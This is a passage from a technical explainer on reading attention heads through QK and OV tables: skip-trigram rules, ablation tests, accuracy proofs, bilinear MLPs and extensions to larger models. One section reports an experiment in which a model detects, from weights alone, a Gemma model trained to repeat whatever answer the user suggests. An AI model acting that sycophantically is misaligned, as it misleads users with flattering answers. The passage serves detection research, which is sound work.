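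For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted version has less freedom, so some loss was to be expected. It is more telling that its features also made less sense on inspection and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads.

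Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether where a head looks and what it moves are coupled. If the two were independent, one could find features without considering attention and then let the heads move them. Features found this way were harder to interpret when used in a single-head transcoder. They reconstructed the layer somewhat better when very few were active, but otherwise did about as well or substantially worse. The team concluded that the two are probably coupled, which supports reading a QK entry in the tables together with the OV row it brings in.

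An earlier attempt by the same team came closer to recovering individual skip-trigrams. It trained a substitute layer with many heads, using a penalty for each head of the form

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV}$ is $W_O W_V$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose a head holds four independent skip-trigrams, each adding 1 to both norms. With β = 0.75, the penalty is $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads, each with rank-one matrices, would cost 1 each, or 4 in total, so the penalty favours splitting them.

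The upper limit on β keeps a head whole when its parts belong together. If a head matches three kinds of context and must be able to move any of three kinds of information in each, its penalty is $(3 \times 3)^{0.75} = 5.2$. Splitting it would take nine rank-one heads, with a total penalty of 9.

Some heads in the substitute layer did implement specific skip-trigrams, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that they had not optimised the training well enough, and moved on to simpler experiments. There they found no sign that skip-trigrams are a separate class of behaviour, because features varied continuously in how much information they moved. If skip-trigrams were a separate class, one would expect many features that move a single piece of information and a distinct group, such as copying features, that move a lot.

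He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a substitute layer. They replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model with twelve heads per layer, with about 6,000 heads that each write in a single direction. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each new head's output. About half of the new heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The main text of the paper puts the share spread over several heads at only 25%, but the detailed breakdown in the appendix gives about half.)

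Bushnaq and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by splitting the weights into simple pieces. In one layer of a four-layer language model, every piece of the query and key weights spanned more than one head. One piece of the query weights controlled attention to recent tokens, and removing it sharply reduced such attention in every head that had it. The heads' OV matrices overlapped little more than random matrices would, so the heads seem to attend to the same positions but move different information.

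These are all deeper models with MLP layers. They make it plausible that heads in a one-layer attention-only model also share rules, but do not show how often.

### How to look for shared rules

A one-layer model has few enough heads to check directly. For each rule on the ranked list, the reader looks up the destination's row in every head's QK table and notes which heads favour the same source and which favour the destination token itself. The results of Bushnaq and colleagues show that heads that share a source are not necessarily redundant, so the next step is to compare what those heads write.

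Let $r_h(x)$ be the centred OV row of token $x$ in head $h$. For two heads $h$ and $k$, compute the cosine similarity

$$\frac{r_h(x)\cdot r_k(x)}{\lVert r_h(x)\rVert\,\lVert r_k(x)\rVert}$$

A value near −1 means the two heads cancel when they both attend to $x$. In the worked example, it is exactly −1 for tokens 1 and 2. Twelve heads require 66 comparisons between pairs of heads and 12 between each head and the direct path. Similarities between the rows of randomly chosen tokens provide a baseline.

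Comparing heads row by row is better than averaging over whole tables, because two heads may cancel for some tokens and reinforce each other for others. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a similar mixture in small attention models trained on regression tasks. The heads formed positive and negative pairs, and when three heads handled two tasks, one was the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second. A negative row without a positive partner is more likely to be ordinary suppression, as in the GPT-2 head that McDougall and colleagues studied.

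Once a cancelling pair is found, the hidden source should be a token that scores far higher in one head than in the other and has a nearly empty OV row in the head where it scores higher. For destination 1 in the example, that token is 0. Combining it with the positive entry from 1 to 4 recovers the rule "0 … 1 → 4".

Opposite rows show only that two heads could cancel. To find out whether they do so on real text, ablate the heads, which means setting their output to zero, first one at a time and then together. In the worked example, this changes the logit of 4 as follows:

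| Text | Both heads | Without predicting head | Without cancelling head | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 1 | 5.91 | −0.01 | 5.92 | 0 |
| 6 3 1 | 0 | −5.92 | 5.92 | 0 |

In the text without 0, where the next token is random, removing the predicting head raises the average loss by 0.41 and removing the cancelling head raises it by 2.97. Removing both leaves it unchanged. If removing two heads together raises the loss by much less than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, the heads are probably cancelling each other.

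Redundant heads show the opposite pattern, where removing one does little damage unless the other is also removed. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that language models often have many heads that seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text, so a small effect from removing one head does not prove that its rule is unimportant.

These tests should measure the loss of the whole model, not how well a head does alone. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network whose eight small heads had to learn thousands of skip-trigrams. Sharpening a head's attention made that head better at the task on its own, but often made the whole network worse.

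Testing pairs can still miss a rule that depends on more than two heads, such as "0 … 4 → 9" in the four-head model. In a one-layer model, one can run the model once on each text, store what every head adds to the residual stream, and use these stored outputs to recompute the logits for any selection of heads. Twelve heads give 4,096 selections, which is few enough to test them all. With 32 heads there are over four billion, so one has to test a sample.

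## Testing the tables against the running model

A rule from the tables implies something about the model's output, so we can check the rule by running the model. The tests below start with a single rule and end with the whole model.

### One rule on constructed prompts

To test "keep … in → mind", one can run the model on two prompts that differ only in the source token, such as "keep the deadline in" and "miss the deadline in", and compare the log-odds of *mind* against a token that the rule should not affect. Replacing *keep* works better than deleting it, because deletion shifts the other tokens and spreads the attention over fewer tokens. The replacement can also affect the result, so it is worth trying several.

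The tables also give the expected size of the change. For the six-token head, replacing the first word of "mind the bay in" with *keep* should raise the logit of *mind* by 2.84. If the logit rises by only 1, another head may be cancelling part of the effect, or another token may be receiving some of the attention.

The words between source and destination matter too. When Elhage and colleagues tested their theory of induction heads in a two-layer model, they used random tokens repeated three times, because such text lacks the usual statistical patterns of language. Putting random tokens between *keep* and *in* would likewise show whether the rule works without the words that usually separate them.

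A rule can pass this test and still hardly matter, since the prompts were built to trigger it. The test also doesn't show which head is responsible.

### Splitting real predictions

The next test uses ordinary text. At each position, it multiplies every head's recorded attention weights by the matching OV rows and adds the direct path. The total should equal the model's logits after accounting for the final normalisation. A mismatch means there is a mistake in the tables, such as a missing bias.

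A match doesn't show that the tables contain learned rules, because the sum is an algebraic identity and would match just as well for an untrained model whose tables contain only noise. The split is useful because it shows how much each term contributes. Suppose *mind* leads the average token by 5 after "keep the deadline in", with 2 from the direct path, 2.3 from *keep* through one head, and 0.7 from everything else. The rule then accounts for a little under half of the lead.

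Attention weights alone would be a poor test of the tables, because a head may attend to a token that contributes nothing to its output. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each weight by the length of the source token's value vector when they plot attention.

This test uses the recorded attention weights, so it checks the OV table and the direct path but doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

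### Deleting entries and measuring the loss

Deleting part of a model shows whether the model's predictions depend on it. Elhage and colleagues describe a procedure for deleting whole groups of terms, which takes two runs in a one-layer model. The first run records the normal loss. The second sets every head's output to zero, leaving only the direct path. The difference in loss is the heads' combined contribution.

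One can't delete a single OV entry by editing the weights, because each weight affects many entries. Instead, wherever *keep* gets attention weight $a$, one subtracts $a$ times its entry for *mind* from the *mind* logit. For a QK entry, setting the score to minus infinity removes the source, but the other sources then share its attention, so their effects change too. Setting the score to zero doesn't remove the source, because zero is an ordinary score. Setting it to the average for that destination tests what would happen if *keep* were an ordinary token.

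Deleting the listed rules tests whether the model needs them, while deleting every other entry tests whether they are enough on their own. The second test is much harder to pass because thousands of small entries can add up.

Random deletions can make a description look better than it is if their errors cancel. In *Interpreting LM Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues require their decomposition of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model to reproduce the model's output even when an adversary chooses which supposedly irrelevant pieces to remove. A rule list could be tested the same way, by searching for the unlisted entries whose joint deletion does the most damage.

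### Replacing the model with a sum of rules

Deletion leaves the softmax in place, so sources still compete. The strongest test removes the competition and gives each rule a fixed effect:

$$\hat\ell_c = D_{bc} + \sum_h \sum_j \frac{e^{s^h_{b a_j}}}{\bar Z^h_b}\, O^h_{a_j c}$$

Here $b$ is the current token, $a_j$ is the token at position $j$, $D$ is the direct path, and $s^h$ and $O^h$ are the QK and OV entries of head $h$. In the real head, the softmax denominator depends on every token in the text. Here a constant $\bar Z$ replaces it, so no source can affect another. The value of $\bar Z$ has to come from data. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* samples such denominators from a calibration text representative of the kind of text under study. $\bar Z$ should also vary with position, since the denominator grows with the length of the text.

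Reusing a denominator from a different context can cause large errors, as the six-token head shows. The denominator for "keep the bay in" is 57.6. Using it for "import keep the bay in" makes *keep* add 2.84 to the logit of *mind* instead of 0.05, and gives *import* a weight of 52 instead of 0.98. The OV row for *import* is empty, so its incorrect weight doesn't affect the logits here, but an entry of 0.1 would add 5.2 to a logit.

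The test compares losses on the same text. If the direct path alone has an invented loss of 5.0, the sum of rules 4.3 and the full model 4.0, the rules recover 70% of the full model's improvement over the direct path. A separately trained bigram model is a fairer baseline than the direct path, because the heads learn some of the bigram statistics in the full model.

One can also train a new sum of rules on the text instead of taking the rules from the weights. If the best sum still performs much worse than the model, as it does on Shlegeris's exclusive-or strings, the gap comes from the format rather than from a bad choice of denominators.

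The only known result for a language model is informal. Participants in REMIX, a programme for interpretability research similar to Redwood Research's own, tried to find out how well bigrams and skip-trigrams describe the model. Shlegeris summarised their results in 2023, saying that the model is "somewhat but not excellently described" as a combination of the two. He gave no loss figures and said that a clearer account might follow. Nobody appears to have since published a measurement of how much of a trained model's performance its skip-trigrams explain.

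The closest published work, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, finds that rules based on short runs of words approximate a transformer's predictions well when those predictions vary little between training runs, including in contexts that are common enough in the training data. But these rules come from counting text, not from the weights. A close match shows what the predictions resemble, but the tables could still produce them in some other way.

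### Proving accuracy from the tables

All of these tests use a sample of text. Gross and colleagues studied models that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and instead proved how accurate those models are on every possible input.

In these models, the QK score hardly depends on the destination and rises steadily with the source, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number. One pattern accounts for nearly the whole QK table and is about 600 times as strong as the next. The OV table shows copying, since each number except roughly the seven smallest raises its own logit most. All four numbers in a sequence are that small only about once in 7,000 sequences. The direct path contributes very little.

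To turn this explanation into a proof, one must also show that the remaining irregularities never add up to a wrong answer, or count the cases where they might. Gross and colleagues do this with "pessimal ablation", which sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that hurt the model's performance most. The model is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as it is under this ablation.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the two tables and a property of single heads. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, where the head has to favour 50 over some wrong answer. As in the analysis of the exclusive-or strings, the sign of 50's lead depends on a sum with one term per token. Call the terms $T_{50}$, $T_{20}$ and so on, and ignore position for now. Then

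$$T_{50}+T_{20}+T_{30}+T_{10} = \tfrac12\left(T_{50}+2T_{20}+T_{10}\right) + \tfrac12\left(T_{50}+2T_{30}+T_{10}\right)$$

If the model gets both 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10 right, it must also get the original sequence right, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. To account for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order of the tokens.

Still shorter proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers by finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately and adding the results, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 10 when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Moving the second part's average for each last number into the first part before taking the minimums gives the correct total of 10. This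 method raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the tables and check up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use separate worst cases, checking pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the QK table and direct path cheaply | 2 million | 28.3% |

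These are averages over 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two. The last proof saves little computation for such a small vocabulary, but its approximations avoid some matrix multiplication.

This particular explanation guarantees an accuracy of only 28.3%, though the models could still be right most of the time. The main obstacle to a higher bound is small errors with no recognisable pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the QK table by a single pattern, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound became useless. Models whose QK tables were closer to a single pattern tended to have better bounds, so the bound partly measures how accurate the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found the OV table hard to shorten and still had to multiply it out in their proofs.

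This is the best evidence that the tables can account for a model's behaviour, but the task suits them unusually well. The destination barely affects attention, so the model hardly needs skip-trigrams. The averaging step also requires a single head, because two heads have different softmax denominators and their terms can't be added this way. Extending the proof to a twelve-head language model would require a new argument and far more computation.

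### A two-head model that finds the unrepeated name

Adhikari's study, first posted in October 2025, tests what a second head adds on a symbolic version of indirect-object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be *Mary*, the name that appears only once. Adhikari reduced this to a start marker, two names, a repetition of one of them and an end marker, after which the model has to give the other name. With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and each training batch contained all of them.

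A model without heads does no better than chance among the six names. With one head, the model gives each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50%. With two heads of half the size, which together have the same number of parameters, the model reaches 100% accuracy.

Splitting the output by head shows that the first head mostly raises both names, while the second mostly raises the correct name and lowers the repeated one. If each effect had a size of 1, the correct name would get 1 + 1 = 2 and the repeated name 1 − 1 = 0. The division isn't exact, because part of the second head's output also raises both names.

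Adhikari says bigram and skip-gram models cannot do the task. This is true if the rules ignore position. Suppose each mention of a name adds $p$ to its own logit and $q$ to every other name's. After "Ann Bob Ann", the logits are $p+2q$ for *Bob*, $2p+q$ for *Ann* and $3q$ for a name that does not appear. The logit for *Bob* is higher than the one for *Ann* only if $q>p$, and higher than the one for the absent name only if $p>q$, so *Bob* cannot have the highest logit. Letting these effects vary by name doesn't help, because averaging a set of rules that worked over all permutations of the names would give rules of this form that also worked.

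Rules that use position can solve the task. If each of the first two names adds 2 to its own logit and the third subtracts 1 from its own, *Bob* gets 2, *Ann* gets 1 and absent names get 0. Two heads with fixed attention could implement these rules, one copying the first two names and the other suppressing the third. A single head isn't enough because it can't copy a name at one position and suppress it at another.

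The 100% result therefore shows that two heads can learn the task, but not that their behaviour goes beyond a sum of position-dependent rules. Adhikari also trained a version without position information, which reached about 70% accuracy. Both of its heads attended mainly to the correct name. Since training covered every possible sequence, neither accuracy measures how well the models handle new ones.

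### What counts as understanding

Elhage and colleagues wrote that after path expansion, "all parameters are contextualized and understandable" in a one-layer model. A single number in $W_V$ means nothing by itself, but an OV entry connects two known tokens. They compared the expanded model to the weights of a giant linear regression or the contents of a large database. The algorithm is understood, but the tables have far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind at once.

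By Shlegeris's stricter standard, we understand a parameter only if we can say what role it plays without learning about the other parameters or the data. The exclusive-or model fails this standard, and so does Wong's toy head, which answers questions about Astrid correctly even though the OV row for *Astrid* is empty. Wong adds that a layer with spare capacity can store the same facts in infinitely many ways, some of which spread them over several heads and the direct path.

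By this standard, an ordinary linear regression with correlated variables isn't understandable either, and Elhage and colleagues had warned about that problem. But their comparison with regression slightly overstates what the tables show. A regression coefficient gives the exact effect of changing one variable while the others stay the same, whereas an OV entry does this only when the attention weights are frozen.

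The training data can explain some entries without the rest of the table. Im and colleagues derived early OV weights from text statistics. They also compared their theory with Pythia-1.4B, a much larger language model, and found strong agreement early in training. The weights later drifted away from these simple associations, starting in the earlier layers, so the data is most useful for explaining entries early in training.

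Olah agreed that researchers should use data, much as someone reverse-engineering a program benefits from watching it run, but gave an example of how a narrow choice of data can mislead. In the early days of Anthropic, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared at once, but the explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. Olah therefore thought it might be better to train a toy model on a narrow task than to study a large model on a narrow selection of text. Adhikari's model is a toy model trained on a narrow task, and the 60 sequences are its entire training set.

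The test with fixed denominators supports both Shlegeris and Olah. The denominators have to come from data, as Shlegeris would expect. But *import* hardly affects denominators calibrated on novels, and the resulting rules fail on Python code, which is Olah's worry. The full tables with their softmax work for both novels and Python code.

Olah suggested that we keep the general account and then "bind" it to a particular kind of text. If we know which sources occur together in that text, we can tell which rules will block one another. The calibration text in *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* serves much the same purpose. The tables stay the same when the kind of text changes, but we have to sample new denominators and repeat the tests.

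## Reading the same tables in larger models

Most language models have MLP layers and many attention layers. One can still compute QK and OV tables for their heads with the same matrix products, but the tables no longer account for the whole output. For heads after the first layer, the tables also leave out part of the input.

### What the tables still cover

Suppose we add an MLP after the heads of a one-layer model. If $x_i$ is the residual stream once the heads have written to it, and $m$ is the function that the MLP computes, the logits become

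$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j + W_U\, m(x_i)$$

The direct path and the heads' terms are unchanged. The heads still read plain embeddings, so their QK tables are as accurate as in the attention-only model. But the OV tables now give only a source token's direct effect on the logits. The MLP also reads what the heads write, and can strengthen or cancel that effect.

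A second attention layer changes the QK side too. Write $r_i$ for everything that earlier layers have added to the stream at position $i$. Ignoring normalisation, a later head's attention score is

$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M r_j + r_i^\top M e_j + r_i^\top M r_j$$

The token table holds only the first term. In "Doctor Gigamuru … Doctor", an induction head relies on information about the previous word, which is part of $r_j$. The table entry for *Doctor* and *Gigamuru* can therefore be ordinary even though the head attends strongly.

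A later head passes on $r_j$ along with the source's embedding. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and information can go through one head or none in each layer, so there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths from tokens to logits, even without the MLPs. The OV tables cover the 144 paths that use a single head.

Most of the other paths probably carry little information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 28,512 possible links between GPT-2's heads, three per pair, because an earlier head can affect a later one's queries, keys or values. Only 1,051, under 4%, passed the statistical test. Many of these links start in the first two layers, whose heads mostly write information that many later heads read. A first-layer head's OV table can therefore miss much of what the head does.

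OV tables can still be informative in large models. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studies Llama-2 on prompts that forbid a certain word, and compares each token's effect on its own logit with its effect on other tokens' logits. The heads that mattered most tended to suppress the token they attended to. But some heads that didn't matter for the task behaved similarly, so the OV scores alone were not enough to identify the important heads.

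### An MLP that multiplies pairs of inputs

An ordinary MLP can combine any number of inputs in complicated ways, which makes it hard to turn into tables. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoided this by using a bilinear MLP. They trained a one-layer model with eight heads on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each neuron in the MLP computes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them:

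$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)\,(v_a \cdot x)$$

The stream $x$ is the sum of the current token's embedding and what the heads add from earlier source tokens. Multiplying two such sums gives products of the current token with itself, of a source with the current token, and of two sources with each other.

The product of a source and the current token provides the interaction that a single head lacks, so the model can favour *mind* after "keep … in" and *bay* after "keep … at". Suppose one sum in a bilinear neuron equals the attention weight of *keep*, which was 0.948 in the six-token head. Let the other sum be 1 when the current token is *in* and −1 when it is *at*. If the neuron adds three times its output to the logit of *mind* and subtracts the same amount from *bay*, the result is

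| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.84 | −2.84 |
| keep … at | −2.84 | 2.84 |

Without *keep*, the neuron adds nothing. One neuron thus removes the bug "keep … in → bay".

Products of two sources can solve Shlegeris's exclusive-or strings. If one sum is positive for A and negative for B, and the other is positive for C and negative for D, their product is positive for A with C and for B with D, which are exactly the strings that end in T. A single head that attends equally to the earlier letters is then enough.

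To see what the trained model had learned, Pearce and colleagues chose the quotation mark as the output token and listed each head's strongest combinations of source and current token. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights had a verb of speaking as the source and a comma or colon as the current token. The largest weight was 3.79, for "saying … , → quotation mark". This head predicts opening quotation marks, as in *she said, "hello"*. Another head mostly predicts closing ones. Its strongest combinations have an earlier quotation mark as the source and punctuation as the current token, with weights up to 18.67.

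These lists are unusually clean, partly because quotation marks in these stories only open or close speech. The weights also leave out attention, so the rule for *saying* affects the output only to the extent that the head attends to *saying*. The result doesn't show the MLP fixing a bug, since a comma and a colon after *said* call for the same output.

The same model gives weak evidence that MLPs sometimes undo what heads write. For the output *swim*, a strong pattern in the MLP lowers the logit when the text contains words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this cancels simple skip-trigram predictions so that the MLP can make better ones. If they are right, the OV tables overstate how much such words raise the logit for *swim*. The MLP also contributes to the bigram statistics, mostly for ambiguous fragments such as "pre", though some of its strongest bigrams are strange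 and may be interference.

Few large models have bilinear MLPs, but further training can convert an existing model to use them. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B. After 500 million tokens, the converted model had a loss of 2.354, compared with 2.294 for the original after 105 million tokens of the same further training. They warn that conversion may change the model's circuits in unpredictable ways, so an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original.

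### Which heads memorise phrases

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, looked for n-grams and skip n-grams in a two-layer attention-only model without reading its tables. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions, from 100,000 text samples, that suffered most. A program then checked each prediction against four patterns, in this order:

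1. a repeated sequence, as an induction head would complete
2. matching brackets, quotation marks or paired words such as "neither … nor"
3. a skip n-gram from a list compiled by hand
4. an ordinary n-gram

After picking out the heads that attend to the previous or current token and the induction heads, they put the rest in one group:

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 0 |
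| Current token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| N-grams and skip n-grams | 5 | 6 |

Eleven of the 16 heads therefore mainly memorise phrases and patterns. Skip n-grams were the largest category for only one of these, at 43.6% of its predictions. They made up 37.5% and 32.6% of the predictions of two others.

The figures for skip n-grams are probably too low. The list surely missed some, and Wang and colleagues counted bracket closing separately, even though it is also a skip n-gram.

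The head with 43.6% handles phrases such as "keep … safe" and "prevent … from". Unlike "keep … in → mind", these have no fixed destination token. After *keep*, the current token could be *them*, *it* or *children*, so many destination tokens must attend to *keep*. The output is *safe* for all of them, so these rules are not OV-incoherent.

Ablation shows that a prediction depends on a head, but the head's own tables may not contain the rule. One second-layer head specialises in closing brackets, which made up 98% of its sample. For nested brackets, it also relied on first-layer heads. Its token tables could show that an opening bracket makes a closing one more likely, but not how the two layers together keep track of nesting.

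The division of work between layers also changed during training. After 8,500 steps, a first-layer head predicted *ago* in phrases such as "years ago", but by step 50,000 a second-layer head had taken over. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the first-layer heads had stopped predicting some simple phrases and instead supplied information to the second layer. A first-layer head's ranked list could therefore get shorter without the head becoming less useful.

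They also estimated how much information it takes to specify each head's weights without losing accuracy. Second-layer heads that had memorised more patterns tended to have higher estimates. If the same holds in larger models, the estimate could indicate which heads have long rule lists before anyone computes a table.

### Tables without tokens

Since later heads read more than tokens, it makes sense to label the rows and columns of their tables with something else. Bushnaq and colleagues get such labels by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, so that each piece responds to one direction in the stream. In their four-layer model, they split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were in use, with an average of 205 mattering at each position. For one head, leaving out position, the product of the query and key weights becomes

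$$W_Q^\top W_K \approx \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c\,(u_c \cdot u'_{c'})\,v_{c'}'^\top$$

Here $c$ runs over the query pieces and $c'$ over the key pieces. Each $v$ is the direction a piece responds to, and each $u$ is what the piece adds to the query or key. The dot products in the middle form a new QK table with a row for each query piece and a column for each key piece. The model's second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so the table has 720 entries per head instead of 2.5 billion. The model uses rotary embeddings, so the entries also vary with the distance between the two positions.

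One query piece responds to verbs such as *is* and *seems*, and one key piece responds to *it*. Together they make the verb attend to *it* in phrases such as "it is" and "it seems", but they often also link a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence.

The smaller table is less exact than a token table. Someone has to work out what each piece means from the texts where it is active, and the pieces judged important don't fully reproduce the model. Using only those pieces at each position raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

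*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a similar idea to a known circuit in GPT-2 that completes names. In one induction head, a query part labelled "names" and a key part labelled "token followed a name" contributed most to the attention. Editing these two parts removed the induction pattern entirely. A token table has no column for "token followed a name", because that depends on the text before the token.

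### Finding heads from the weights alone

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested how much Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, could work out from another network's weights. Kundu used three character-level transformers, each with four layers of six heads, trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so Claude could not build token tables. Claude could calculate with the remaining matrices but not run the network.

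Each network had one clear induction head, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. Claude multiplied out each head's QK and OV matrices, examined their eigenvalues and compared the connections between heads with those of random matrices. It sometimes named extra heads, and it always missed a previous-token head in the third layer of the Python model because it assumed that such heads had to be in the first layer. When asked which language each network had learned, it answered "English" every time, which was right in 5 of the 15 runs.

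This split makes sense because one can detect copying within the residual stream, for example from the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$, without knowing which token any direction stands for. Identifying the *text* a head copies is much harder without the embedding.

In another experiment, Claude did have the embedding and vocabulary. Kundu trained pairs of Google's 18-layer Gemma 3 270M models so that one in each pair answered questions correctly and the other repeated whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six runs. It built each head's OV table and measured how much more the head copied answer labels, such as "A" or "1", than random tokens.

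The score of six out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only three pairs and both runs on each pair led to the same head. The chance of guessing all three pairs correctly is one in eight. Copying short labels may also be easier to see in OV tables than most forms of sycophancy.

Claude was less successful at locating the difference. The heads it named were in the last two layers, and all six answers failed a test of whether the head attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named heads in earlier layers, and all six answers passed. Kundu did not ablate the late heads, so they may still help copy the suggestion. But the OV tables alone were not enough to find the heads where attention to the suggestion differed most.

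### Training values to be readable

Another approach is to change the model so that its heads are easier to read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters in which some or all heads pass each entry of the value through a sigmoid, which limits it to between 0 and 1. Each entry can then act as a detector for some feature of the source. Penalties during training push the entries toward 0 unless they are useful, or toward either 0 or 1.

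The OV table of a one-layer model would still be valid after this change. The head applies the sigmoid to each source token's value vector before averaging, so the OV row for a token with embedding $e$ is $W_U W_O\, \sigma(W_V e)$.

Oskin counted an entry as selective if it varied with the text and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for more than half of the tokens. With only the penalty that pushes entries toward 0, between 44% and 62% were selective, depending on the design. The share rose to between 70% and 95% in the deepest layers. Only about half of the selective entries had a clear meaning. For example, one responded most to *body*, *mind*, *love*, *point* and *idea*.

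The models did about as well as an ordinary one on most tests. Limiting the values of every head, with no other penalty, caused the clearest loss, reducing accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 25.4% to 21.4%. Each design was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

Oskin had first tried to make each head's *output* readable by tying it to the vocabulary. The heads then learned a constant that reproduced overall word frequencies, whatever the text. After "It was the best of times, it was the", an ordinary model predicted *worst*, but translating its heads' outputs into tokens gave an incoherent list with *worst* below 44,000th place. The outputs of some MLP neurons did translate into sensible groups of words. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that deeper heads often pass later layers information that has no useful translation into tokens.

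### Do larger models have skip-trigram bugs?

No study seems to have demonstrated a skip-trigram bug in a larger model, so the question that Elhage and colleagues raised in 2021 is still open. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* analyses the bug mathematically but doesn't measure it in larger models. The closest observation is the unrelated *it* that Bushnaq and colleagues found, which is a mistake in where the model attends. They did not show that this mistake makes a wrong next token more likely.

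The cause of the bug remains at any depth. In "keep the deadline in" and "keep the deadline at", the residual stream at *keep* is identical in every layer, because a position can't receive information from later tokens. Whatever a head copies from *keep* is therefore the same in both texts, apart from its attention weight. But the rest of the network can correct more in a larger model. MLPs can combine *keep* with the current token, and a computation can be spread across several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found in their four-layer model. The transcoder experiments by Jermyn and colleagues gave moderate evidence that this also happens in a deeper transformer.

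A test would have to separate the head's error from the correction. One could replace *keep* with another verb in "keep the deadline in" and measure how the final logit of *bay* changes relative to that of *mind*. One would then compute what each head writes directly from *keep* to those two logits, using the recorded stream instead of the token embedding. If a head favours *bay* but the final prediction doesn't, that head has the bug and the rest of the model compensates for it. Measuring how common such bugs are would require repeating this for many phrases, chosen by searching the training text as for one-layer models.
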